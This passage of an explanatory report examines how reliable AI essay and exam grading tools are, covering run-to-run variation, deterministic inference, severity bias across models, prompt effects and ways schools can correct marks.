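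A comparison with people is fair only under similar conditions. Millière and Rathkopf recount a study in which people beat language models at complicated sentence structures, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples into the prompt, the models did at least as well as the people. If a school's examiners get a meeting and sample scripts before they start marking, the grading tool should get the same guidance before anyone compares the two.

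The error that remained after fine-tuning was largest on the papers where the two human graders disagreed. This is partly because the reference mark is the average of the two graders' marks, which is less certain when they differ. The rest is consistent with an unclear rubric or work that is hard to mark, and no change to the model will fix either.

### Whether an argument says it must remain

An argument for a principled limit has to explain why no improvement would remove the fault. A plausible explanation in the strict case is that a model receives the rubric and the harsh instruction in one continuous text, and the rubric called for partial credit while the harsh instruction ruled it out. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested four models under seven kinds of disturbance, and all four, including the strongest, broke down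 when instructions conflicted.

But the exam results don't support a limit of this kind. If the conflict caused the collapse, removing the list of credits for each part should have helped. Instead, it increased the error in all five models tested on the computer-vision exam, although some of the conflict remained because the rubric stayed in the prompt. More importantly, the fine-tuned models received the same contradictory text and graded normally. Habibullah and colleagues leave the mechanism open. Their fix works anyway, but without an explanation it is hard to predict which other instructions would cause similar trouble.

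Some arguments for principled limits are much stronger than others. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives five weaknesses, including invented statements, from the theory of computation and the limits of finite data, and concludes that larger models will still have them. Such a result applies to any system that meets its assumptions, so a buyer should ask whether the grading tool meets them.

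Millière and Rathkopf, for example, cite theoretical work showing that a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, can't solve many step-by-step problems if it has to answer immediately. The limit remains, but it doesn't apply to a model that writes out intermediate steps first. The two also cite the argument that models can't count letters reliably without a tool that runs computer code. A grading tool can likewise use ordinary software to check word limits, a calculator to do sums, and a proof checker to verify each step of a formal proof. A teacher can tell it what happened in class.

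Each tool added to the model handles only part of grading. A calculator gets the sum right, but the model still has to copy the right numbers from the student's work. A proof checker can't judge whether a student's explanation is clear. Even so, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that reliable systems need measures outside the model.

### Who holds the fix

If teachers can add their own marking instructions, the easiest fix for overly strict grading is to leave out any instruction to withhold credit. If that instruction is in the vendor's hidden prompt, only the vendor can remove it, and the school sees only the low marks. Fine-tuning needs thousands of marked answers and technical staff, so it is beyond most schools, but a vendor or a large examination board could do it. The model's developer could also train future models to handle instructions to withhold credit better.

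Schools can still test for the fault. Habibullah and colleagues recommend trying several versions of the prompt, including some that instructors have written. Under a neutral prompt, the best open-weights configuration was about one point less accurate than the best Gemini configuration. Under the strict instruction, the open-weights configuration's average error was nearly 14 points larger than Gemini's neutral result. A demonstration with the vendor's own prompt would not reveal this increase in error.

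*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of failures in AI agents, separates failures that better engineering can probably remove from ones that may need a different design, and notes that some problems have both layers. In the strict case, the collapse to near-zero marks is a fixable fault, because deleting two sentences from the prompt removes it, as does fine-tuning in the models tested. The broader effect of wording on a model's severity is better described as a reducible error. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the effect of harsh instructions, but an instruction to be lenient still raised one tuned model's error by 1.81 points on the second exam. Part of the remaining disagreement with human marks is a limit of grading itself. Nothing in the grading study points to a principled limit of language models.

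## Different grades for the same text

When Fobizz stopped offering its grading tool by default, it blamed the unreliable results on a structural limitation of the technology. The German tests had measured how much grades varied from run to run but had not identified the cause. Engineers have since identified two causes in the software that runs a model. It chooses words partly at random, and on shared servers it rounds numbers slightly differently from one moment to the next. Someone who controls that software can remove both, but most vendors of grading tools don't control it.

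A school can measure the variation without technical help. It can submit about five real texts, including some near a grade boundary, ten times each, always as a new student's work because a tool such as FelloFish takes earlier drafts into account. The submissions can be spread over several days and times of day, since server load can affect the results. Dividing the gap between a text's highest and lowest scores by 3.1, or by 2.3 for five runs, estimates the standard deviation, the typical distance of a single score from the text's average. Ten identical scores may only mean that the tool saved its first result and displayed it again, which the school can check by changing a comma and submitting the text once more.

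### Chance in the choice of words

With the probabilities in the flood essay example, two gradings would match about 40 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 61 percent at 0.5.

The model usually writes reasoning or comments before the mark, and the software chooses each word of them the same way it chooses the mark, so the variation starts there. One run may begin by noting that the essay lacks a paragraph on land use, and another by noting its clear account of rainfall. The two marks are then based on different comments about the same essay.

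AlGhamdi cites a 2026 experiment by Xue and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked each answer five times at temperature 0 and five times at temperature 1. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among repeated markings beyond what chance would produce, was 0.985 at temperature 0 and 0.750 at temperature 1. A pre-registered audit, described in the next section, also attributes much of the variation to temperature.

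*Beyond Unit Tests* (Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro, 2026) measured how much grades varied in a university machine learning course. Students handed in notebooks, which combine code, its output, charts and written explanations. Four OpenAI models each graded the same 23 students' homework five times.

| Model | Lowest temperature | Same total in all five runs | Widest gap for one student | Cost per student and run |
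|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 0 | 65.2% | 1.0 points | $0.11 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 | 47.8% | 3.0 points | $0.02 |
| gpt-5-mini | 1 | 13.0% | 6.5 points | $0.03 |
| gpt-5 | 1 | 13.0% | 5.0 points | $0.16 |

With gpt-5, only 3 of the 23 students got the same total every time. Hajizada and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to temperature, because the two gpt-5 models don't accept a value below 1. That is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways, and temperature can't be the whole explanation, because gpt-4.1-mini can run at zero and 12 of the 23 students still got varying totals from it.

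The tool also labeled its confidence in each answer's mark as low, medium or high, so that staff could check doubtful marks first. With gpt-5-mini, 9.7 percent of these labels changed between runs. Chance therefore affected both the marks and which ones staff would check first.

Hajizada and colleagues conclude that schools should choose grading models for stability and resistance to manipulation rather than benchmark results. Their data don't fully support this, because they compared only the two gpt-4.1 models with human markers. The average of five gpt-5 runs might have been closer to the instructors' marks than one steady gpt-4.1 run.

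### Rounding on shared servers

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it gets 1004 and rounds that to 1000. Adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1008, which it rounds to 1010. Running a language model involves a huge number of such sums.

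In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab rejects the once-common explanation that results vary at temperature zero because graphics processors divide a sum among many cores, which may finish in an unpredictable order. He multiplied the same two large tables of numbers a thousand times on one graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time. But when he calculated the first row of a product by itself, the result differed from the same row calculated as part of the whole table.

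The difference matters because a server processes requests from several users together, in a batch. The batch size changes with demand, and the software divides its sums differently for large and small batches. The numbers behind a student's grade therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The same batch always gives the same result, but users can't control which other requests are in it. Other kinds of processors have the same problem.

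Thinking Machines Lab tested the effect by asking a large open-weights model, Qwen3-235B, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman a thousand times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Starting at the next token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City."

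Rounding can change a model's choice of word only when the two most likely words are almost tied. If a tool asks only for a mark, and its model gives a 3 a probability of 55 percent and a 4 a probability of 30 percent, rounding is unlikely to change the result. A model that writes several hundred words before the mark passes many near-ties, and a different word at any of them can change what follows. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found the problem especially severe in reasoning models, where small rounding differences in the first words can lead to different chains of thought and change the accuracy of the answer. This may be why Gemini Flash-Lite, in the exam study in the previous section, repeated its marks for only 59 percent of the answers on one exam at temperature zero. A study of physics essays, covered in the next section,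 also found unstable marks at that setting.

### Making a server repeatable

The fix is to divide every sum in the same way, whatever else the server is doing. If a calculation covers 1,000 numbers and four cores are free, ordinary software might give each core 250. The repeatable version always uses pieces of 256, with a last piece of 232, however many cores are free. With this change, all thousand answers about Feynman were identical.

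Making the output repeatable slows the server. In a test with a small model on one graphics processor, a thousand short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes how the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running models, built on this work and cut the average slowdown to about 34 percent. In their tests, the ordinary software gave up to 18 different answers to the same request in 50 tries, while the repeatable version gave one. SGLang can also repeat answers at temperatures above zero. It calculates the random choices from a seed, so the same text with the same seed always gets the same answer.

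When LMSYS published these results, the option supported only one broad class of model designs and models spread over at most two processors. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and for experiments that others need to repeat. A slowdown of a third is acceptable for grading because a class set can run overnight, and it takes less computing time than marking each essay twice.

### What a vendor can ask for

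Most vendors rent the model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Whoever runs the server has to switch on the repeatable version when starting the server, so these vendors can't use the fix unless the company offers it. In late 2026, the newest models give vendors few settings that help.

OpenAI's *Changelog* for September 3, 2026 states that GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature. The model also no longer reports the probabilities of the words it chose. With those probabilities, a tool could detect from one run that a 4 was nearly as likely as a 3. This information was incomplete when the model reasoned before grading, because the probabilities depended on the reasoning it happened to write. Without them, a vendor has to grade the text several times to find out how close the decision was.

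Claude Fable 5.2 keeps its predecessor's limits on the temperature setting, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Google's models have ignored the setting since Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Google plans for future generations to reject requests that include it. Google advises developers who want more consistent answers to write explicit rules into their instructions. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* suggests adjusting the amount of reasoning and setting a fixed format for the answer. Clearer rules may reduce the variation by making one mark far more likely than the others, but the choice is still random.

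Some services let developers set a seed, but without the guarantee SGLang gives. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* says a seed makes answers "(mostly) deterministic," and Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* promises only a best effort to repeat an answer. Microsoft also hosts OpenAI's models, and its *reproducible output* warns that answers can still differ when the seed and the reported server configuration are the same. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user on OpenAI's forum complained that the company's newer interface has no seed setting and that the older one lists it as deprecated.

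A vendor can keep using an older model that still accepts temperature zero, such as gpt-4.1, for as long as OpenAI offers it. That removes the random choice of words but not the rounding. To remove both, the vendor can run an open-weights model on its own servers, though its marks may be less accurate. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Schaus and Ronval, 2026) compared one such model, GLM 5.3 Flash, with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four university entrance exams in mathematics. On average, GLM's marks differed from the human marks by 6.0 to 12.8 percent of the scale, and Gemini's by 4.7 to 7.1 percent.

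### How steady a rented model can be

Schaus and Ronval also tested how consistently Gemini graded by having it mark the 435 geometry exam papers, each out of 40, in four separate runs. Google ignores the temperature setting for this generation of models, so the researchers presumably could not lower it.

Students got the same total in 67.5 percent of comparisons between two runs, and the average difference was 0.58 points. Across all four runs, 49.0 percent of students got the same total, while 30 students had totals that differed by more than 3 points. The intraclass correlation was 0.991, though the wide range of marks, from 0 to 37.5, inflates it, as the mix of texts did for Fobizz. AlGhamdi got 0.96 when Claude Opus 4.6 graded 15 handwritten papers twice, a week apart.

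The method probably explains much of this steadiness. The model decides only whether the student met each of 28 criteria, such as finding the right coordinates, and ordinary software adds up the points. Two runs agreed on 98.4 percent of these decisions, but small differences add up across an exam. If the decisions varied independently, two runs would agree on all 28 for only about 64 percent of the papers, close to the 67.5 percent that got identical totals.

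The model's grades varied most on two criteria for a geometry proof, which required it to judge whether the student's written argument was sufficient. All four runs agreed on 88.3 percent of the papers for one criterion and 91.5 percent for the other. For equations, coordinates and exact values, agreement was usually between 96 and 100 percent. Grading an essay on the voting age or on floods consists mostly of judgments like those on the proof, so essay marks are unlikely to be as steady as these exam totals.

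Because of the remaining variation, 23 students (5.3 percent) passed in some runs and failed in others. Their average mark was 19.88, just below the pass mark of 20. This exam decides who may study civil engineering, so with a single run, chance would have decided whether some of them could.

Human markers vary too. Schaus and Ronval cite studies in which an average script got higher marks when it followed weak scripts and lower marks when it followed strong ones. The tool avoids this problem because it grades each answer in a separate request. But the human markers graded the geometry papers only once, so the study doesn't show whether they would have repeated their own marks more or less closely than Gemini did.

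### Averaging several runs

A vendor that can't remove the variation can reduce it by grading each text several times and averaging the grades. If the runs vary independently, averaging divides the standard deviation of the grade by the square root of the number of runs.

Dividing FelloFish's average spread of 12 points over ten runs by 3.1 gives a standard deviation of about 3.9. Averaging four runs reduces this to about 1.9, and averaging sixteen reduces it to about 1. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many runs.

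The table shows what this means for a student whose long-run average is 2 points above a grade boundary. The costs are for 30 essays, assuming that each run sends the model 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words of instructions, rubric and essay) and that the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and comments. The two models' prices come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Runs per essay | Standard deviation | Chance of the lower grade | Cost with GPT-6 Luna | Cost with Claude Fable 5.2 |
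|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 points | 30% | $0.02 | $1.68 |
| 4 | 1.9 points | 15% | $0.08 | $6.72 |
| 16 | 1.0 points | 2% | $0.34 | $26.88 |

The table assumes that grades vary by the same amount with both models, which a vendor would have to check. Models that reason at length would cost more, because the companies charge for the reasoning as output. Longer work also costs more. Grading the notebook homework five times with gpt-4.1 cost $12.07 for the class, while an instructor estimated that grading it by hand would take ten hours. Money is therefore rarely the obstacle for a school. But a vendor that charges a flat license fee pays for every extra run itself, so a buyer should ask how many runs each grade is based on.

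Averaging several grades for the same text would have made the 2024 Fobizz tool much more consistent. Its intraclass correlation of 0.718 for single grades would rise to about 0.91 for the average of four grades and about 0.98 for the average of sixteen. A vendor can therefore reduce the random part of the variation that Fobizz called structural as far as it is willing to pay for repeated grading.

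Some texts need far more runs than others. The text whose scores varied most in Edaira had a spread of 35 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. Averaging about 130 runs would bring that down to 1. It would be more sensible for the tool to show the teacher that the runs disagree. This is a form of deferral, in which uncertain cases go to a human marker. Hajizada and colleagues cite a 2026 system by Korthals and colleagues that does this and reduces the markers' workload.

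Averaging cannot correct an error that every run makes. In the geometry exam, the average of four runs was 1.87 points from the human marks, and the single runs were between 1.88 and 2.01 points away. Variation between runs accounted for about a tenth of the squared difference from the human marks, so Gemini would have disagreed with the humans almost as much even if it had given the same grades every time. Human mistakes caused part of the remaining difference. When Schaus and Ronval checked some of the largest disagreements, they found papers where a marker had clicked the wrong box, in some cases giving full credit for a blank answer.

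Averaging also works only on numbers. Four runs produce four sets of comments, and the tool has to choose one or have the model write a fifth. If the average is 3.25 and the tool shows the comments from the run that gave a 4, the comments explain a different grade from the one the student received. A tool that grades each criterion separately avoids much of this problem, because it can take the majority decision on each criterion and show a comment from a run that agreed with it. An odd number of runs rules out ties, which occurred in 0.84 percent of the decisions on the geometry exam.

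### What a repeatable grade leaves open

By the previous section's criteria, a vendor that runs its own servers can fix the problem of identical text getting different grades, while one that rents a model can only reduce it. Neither remedy reduces the model's uncertainty about the grade. If the model assigns almost equal probability to a 3 and a 4, setting the temperature to zero gives the student the same grade every time and hides how close the two were.

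A repeatable grade is useful because a school can reproduce a mark it has to explain months later, and a developer who changes one line of the prompt can see exactly what the change did. But it is dangerous to treat the repetition as confirmation. If a student complains and the teacher runs the essay again, a repeatable tool will return the same mark whether or not it was right. A tool could do this without any change to the servers by storing its first grade, so the fixed grade may be an accident that nobody can detect by running the essay again. Steady marks can also be far from the teachers' marks. In the notebook study, gpt-4.1's marks varied by at most one point per student on the homework, but on nine archived lab tests its totals differed from the teaching staff's by 4 to 20 percent of the maximum on average.

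A system's grades are also repeatable only while the system stays the same. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a system's calculations can change with the hardware or the software version. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images, and advised customers to retest their image-based work. A tool that used either model to read scanned homework could have marked the same page differently before and after the fix.

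Even a repeatable tool can give different grades to texts that differ only trivially. Suppose the model gives the flood essay a 41 percent chance of a 3 and a 40 percent chance of a 4. The student adds a comma, and the chances become 40 and 41. A repeatable tool would then give the first version a 3 every time and the second a 4. This is likely, given the Feynman test, in which differences in the last digits of a calculation were enough to produce 80 different answers. An added comma changes the calculation far more than rounding does.

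If a tool gives an essay the same grade every time, a tester should then make ten versions of the essay that no teacher would mark differently. One might have an extra space, another a corrected typo and another a synonym. The spread of their grades shows how much the tool's marks still depend on irrelevant details. Each version needs grading only once because the tool is repeatable.

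## Stable grades that are still wrong

The three models that Corsi and colleagues tested gave almost the same marks when they graded an assignment again, but they often put it in a different degree class from the human marker. Running them again would hardly have changed this. The assignments came from OpRaise, a research project led by Cambridge. According to Durham University's *Using AI for marking*, the models matched the human marker's class for about 63 percent of assignments from Cambridge, 53 percent from Nottingham and 35 percent from Manchester Metropolitan.

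A tool can consistently mark too strictly, too generously or too close to the middle of the scale. Its marks can also change when someone rewords the prompt, replaces the model or leaves earlier essays in the conversation.

A school can test for all of this with about 30 scripts that two teachers have marked independently. The average difference between the tool's marks and the teachers' marks measures the tool's severity, and the average difference between the two teachers' marks shows how much difference is normal. The school can then repeat the comparison with reworded instructions and after every update.

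### Twelve models as essay markers

Exam boards have long checked whether their examiners are too harsh or too generous. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) ran the same checks on twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen, using 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 were English essays from a public collection, each marked by two trained people. Every model marked each Portuguese essay at least three times at a temperature of 0.7, and all but one did the same with the English essays. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting the data, and reported which predictions held and which failed.

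Nine of the twelve models reached a consistency of 0.80 (on a measure similar to the intraclass correlation) on the Portuguese essays with a single run, and the other three reached it when two runs were averaged. Setting the temperature to zero removed 38 to 100 percent of the variance between runs, depending on the model, but it changed no model's average mark by more than 9 points out of 1,000. A lower temperature therefore makes a harsh model more consistent but leaves it about as harsh.

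The table shows how far each model's marks were from the human marks on average. A minus sign means that the model was stricter.

| Model | Portuguese essays (points out of 1,000) | Correlation with human marks, Portuguese | English essays (percent of the scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | −11.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | −21.1 |
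| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 | −16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | −21.7 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | −16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | −17.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | −17.8 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | −21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | −18.4 |

The most generous and the strictest model were 219 points apart on the same Portuguese essays, although their correlations with the human marks were nearly the same. Correlation measures whether two markers put essays in a similar order, and it doesn't change if one of them takes 100 points off every essay. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation but marked 147 points too low. A vendor that quotes only a correlation leaves out the largest difference between models in this study.

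On the English essays, the two trained raters differed in severity by 0.7 to 1.0 percent of the scale, while the gap between the strictest and the most generous model was 15 to 33 percent. Two raters will naturally be closer together than the extremes of eleven models, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'. However, the raters had trained for the job and the models had only a rubric, so Sunkavalli likens the models to untrained raters, which seems fair.

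On three of the four English essay tasks, even the best model's marks, averaged over three runs, were further from a human rater's marks than a second rater's were. On one of these tasks, the model's typical error (the square root of the average squared difference) was 0.85 points on a scale from 1 to 6, against 0.63 between the two raters. On the fourth task, the best model was slightly closer than the second rater. Sunkavalli concludes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate," meaning that repeated runs make a mark more stable without removing its bias.

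The study limited the models' answers to 100 tokens, so they couldn't write out reasoning before the mark, and models that do so may behave differently. The Portuguese human marks came from websites that correct practice essays, and nobody knows who the markers were. The −189 figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 depends on the accuracy of those marks, but the 219-point gap between models doesn't.

How severely an AI tool marks depends on the combination of model, prompt and task, so studies can find opposite biases without contradicting each other. Smith, Shore and Francis and their co-authors had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 undergraduate bioscience essays on seven criteria, with four different prompts. According to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026), AI tools typically give higher marks than people do. But the models in Corsi and colleagues'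 study marked lower than humans at all three universities, and so did every model on Sunkavalli's English essays. Llama 3.3 was the only model that gave generous marks to the Portuguese essays, and it was far too strict on the English ones. A buyer can't infer a tool's severity from a study of another tool, or from the same tool's results in another subject.

### Marks squeezed toward the middle

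Severity can also differ between strong and weak essays. ai@cam's *AI in university assessment*, a summary of the OpRaise findings, reports that the models pushed marks toward the middle and did worst at grade boundaries and on the strongest and weakest work. In Sunkavalli's Portuguese data, the models' marks averaged 62 points above the human marks for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below for the strongest fifth.

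Part of that gap is a statistical artifact. Human marks depend partly on luck, so the essays with the lowest marks include some that were judged too harshly, and a second marker would tend to mark those higher. Sunkavalli therefore sorted the English essays by the first rater's mark and compared the models with the second rater. On two of the four tasks, all eleven models still compressed the marks into a narrower range. The third task showed no such pattern, and on the fourth, a long narrative, the typical model spread the marks more widely. A school that runs this test should also sort the essays by one teacher's marks and compare the AI's marks with another teacher's.

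Squeezing has a likely cause that engineering can't easily remove. An unsure marker makes the smallest errors by staying near the middle, where most marks are. If a tool's marks correlate 0.5 with the teachers' marks, as they roughly did in the Portuguese data, the tool minimizes its squared error by spreading its marks only half as widely as the teachers do. Widening them to match the teachers' spread would raise the typical error by about 15 percent. Nobody trained these models to minimize their error on these essays, so this can't be the whole explanation. Still, a vendor who restores the full range of grades without improving the tool's judgment will make its marks less accurate on average.

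### Prompts, examples and earlier essays

The strict-assistant prompt that drove some models to zero was an extreme case, but milder changes also affect grading. Sunkavalli reworded the rubric without changing its meaning and checked whether the models stayed in the same order from most generous to strictest. Nearly 95 percent of the pairs of models kept their order with the Portuguese rubric, but only about 78 percent did with the English one. Asking for one overall mark instead of five criterion marks shifted some models' severity by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human marks.

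*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) compared two grading prompts on a discrete mathematics exam taken by 28 students. One demanded explicit evidence and complete justification, and the other allowed credit for valid ideas with imperfect notation. The more generous prompt brought the totals from all six model configurations closer to the instructors' marks. The average error of Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended fell from 12.66 to 8.00 points, but its correlation with the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34, which could be chance with so few students. The correlation barely changed for most of the other configurations, which suggests that the generous prompt corrected the level of the marks but did little to improve how the models ranked the students. The researchers added this prompt after seeing that the strict one marked too harshly, so it was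 fitted to this exam and could be too generous on the next.

Worked examples can also make grades less accurate. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (Tang, Ambrose and Cheng, 2026), GPT-4o and four instructors marked ten handwritten physics answers with a checklist rubric. GPT-4o received either the rubric alone or the rubric with one full-mark answer as an example. The example did little harm on clearly good answers. One middling answer got an average of 14.5 points from the instructors, but 9 to 13 from the model without the example and 3 to 6 with it. A weaker answer got 6.75 from the instructors, but 6.5 to 9.75 from the model without the example and 12.5 to 15.75 with it. One possible reason is that a perfect answer doesn't show how to award partial credit. Ten answers are too few to say how often this happens, but a teacher who gives a grading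 tool one full-mark answer should add a middling one and test the effect.

A wrong answer key produces a particularly stable error, because every run uses the same key. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, tested this with 1,151 school and textbook physics questions and five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared the models' average marks with human marks. The average error was 12.7 percent of the available marks when the models had no solution, 8.3 percent when they had the correct one and 31.6 percent when they had a deliberately false one, for instance with a flipped sign or a value ten times too large. On five questions, all five models gave zero to an answer that the human markers had given full marks. Using several models didn't help, because they were all given the same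 key.

Some tools, and many teachers who use an ordinary chatbot, mark a class in one long conversation, so the model receives the earlier essays and marks as part of its input. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, had Grok 4.1 Fast mark 50 reading reports from a graduate course three times, once with each report in a fresh session, once in a single conversation in alphabetical order, and once in a single conversation in reverse order. The marks in the long conversations differed significantly from those in fresh sessions. The intraclass correlation between the alphabetical and the fresh marks was only 0.37, while the correlation between Grok's repeated runs in a larger test without history was always at least 0.67. In fresh sessions the model also placed more of the reports with low human grades in its bottom fifth, 42 percent compared with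 33 and 25 percent in the long conversations. These percentages fit a group of only 12 reports, so the difference is one or two reports.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a fresh session for each batch of submissions. Sending a separate request for every essay, as in the studies by Corsi and colleagues and by Schaus and Ronval, completely removes the influence of earlier essays. Engineering can therefore fix this fault, and a buyer can ask the vendor whether essays share a conversation.

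### Why a high consistency figure can mislead

A vendor that reports the consistency of repeated runs has held the model and the prompt constant, so its figure leaves out the variation that comes from changing either. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, measures this variation with generalizability theory, which divides the variation in marks among its sources. In the example, three models mark 120 short written requests by learners of English, with four wordings of the same rubric and five runs of each combination. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agree at 0.93, but the figure for whether another suitable prompt and model would rank the learners in the same way is 0.74. Five runs instead of one raise it only to 0.78, while four runs spread over two prompts and two models raise it to 0.88.

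Kishore simulated the data and chose in advance how much variation came from each source, so the results illustrate the arithmetic and are not evidence about any real model. But the same calculation on the variances Sunkavalli published for the Portuguese essays gives a similar result. The consistency of a single run within one model is about 0.91. It falls to 0.72 if switching models counts as error, and to 0.60 if differences in severity count too.

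Averaging grades from several models reduces the biases specific to each one but can't remove a bias they all share. In a simulation, Kishore gave every model a preference for long answers, and the composite grade still agreed with the human raters as well as they agreed with one another. Only a separate check, which compared the length of each answer with the gap between model and human marks, revealed the bias.

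### When the model changes

Sunkavalli's panel included five pairs of older and newer models, and severity shifted in all five. On the 1,000-point Portuguese scale, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 45 points more generous than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points stricter than Sonnet 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more generous than Nova Lite, Llama 4 Maverick was 71 points stricter than Llama 3.3, and Claude Opus 4.6 was 19 points stricter than Opus 4.5. If a vendor had moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two tests, a class whose ability had not changed would have appeared to drop by 133 points.

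Agreement with human marks measurably changed in four of the five pairs, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that severity would change while agreement stayed the same, making updates hard to notice. Checking severity directly is still easier. If a school keeps 20 essays and has the tool mark them again after each update, it will catch a severity change the size of the four larger ones at least 86 percent of the time. Detecting a change as small as the one between the two Opus models takes about 100 essays. All the models ran on Amazon's servers, so the study can't separate a change in the model from a change in the software around it, but both affect a school's grades in the same way.

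A vendor can prevent such shifts during a marking season by requesting a dated version of the model instead of the newest one. With a rented model, this works only while that version remains available. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli halfway through the study, after it had marked the Portuguese essays but not the English ones. An open-weights model on the vendor's own servers stays the same for as long as the vendor keeps it, although a school may prefer a newer model.

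### Correcting severity, and where the correction fails

The simplest correction is to measure the tool's average difference from human marks and add it back. In the table, a teacher and a tool marked the same five essays out of 100. The tool's average is 54 and the teacher's is 60, so the correction adds 6 points to each of the tool's marks.

| Teacher's mark | Tool's mark | Tool's mark plus 6 | Tool's mark, stretched |
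|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 46 | 52 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 56 | 50 |
| 60 | 54 | 60 | 60 |
| 70 | 58 | 64 | 70 |
| 80 | 62 | 68 | 80 |

Adding 6 points to every mark would have solved the problem if the tool had marked every essay 6 points too low. But the tool also squeezes marks into a narrower range, so the average error falls only from 8.4 to 7.2 points. The correction makes the weakest essay's mark less accurate by raising it from 46 to 52. The pass mark is 50, so an essay that the tool had correctly failed now passes.

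The last column uses a better correction. It takes each mark's distance from the tool's average of 54, multiplies it by 2.5 and adds the result to the teacher's average of 60. This fits perfectly here because the example has no random variation. With a real tool, the multiplication would also enlarge random differences, so a gap of 2 points between two runs would become 5. The correction also can't separate two essays that get the same mark from the tool but different marks from the teacher. After a change like the one from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, adding 6 points would leave the marks off by about 13 points out of 100, and this correction would leave them off by about 33.

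Sunkavalli's tests on real essays show the same limits. The models' typical error on the Portuguese essays was 191 points without correction. Adding a constant reduced it to 167 when the constant came from 10 human-marked essays, to 162 with 30 and to 160 with 100. A correction that also rescaled the marks reduced it to 154. So 30 essays give a school nearly all the benefit of adding a constant. Most of the error remains because the models and the humans disagree about particular essays, which adjusting the scale can't fix.

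The effect on pass decisions is larger. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56 percent of all essays, judged by the human marks. After a correction based on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10 percent and wrongly passed 16 percent. About one essay in four still got the wrong result, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of the models should make such decisions alone.

Fine-tuning goes further because the model can learn from marked work which features of an essay earn marks, as well as how generous to be. Habibullah and colleagues' fine-tuned models stayed close to the human marks even under harsh prompts. In a 2026 study by Huang, Palermo and Wilson with 1,768 texts from grades 3 and 4, the fine-tuned GPT-4o mentioned in Mühlhoff's rebuttal also came close to human agreement. A school that buys such a system should ask whose marks it learned from, since it will copy those markers'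 severity and blind spots. The vendor has to repeat the training when it replaces the underlying model, and should test the tool again when it is used for pupils of another age or a new kind of task.

Schools can therefore reduce errors in severity. A school can match a tool's average grade to its own teachers' average with little effort, but it has to do this for each kind of task and again after each update.

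### What "wrong" means when markers differ

All these corrections treat human marks as the standard, and Yeadon and colleagues' study shows how much depends on the quality of those marks. The five models marked answers to short physics questions and essays on topics such as the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Three of them also marked plots that students and AI models had made with code. The researchers used a rank correlation to measure how closely the models' ranking of the work matched the human markers' ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

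| Task | Rank correlation between single models and human marks |
|---|---|
| School and textbook questions, with the correct solution | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| University exam questions, without solutions | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| Plots | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| Essays, without a mark scheme | −0.01 to 0.15 |

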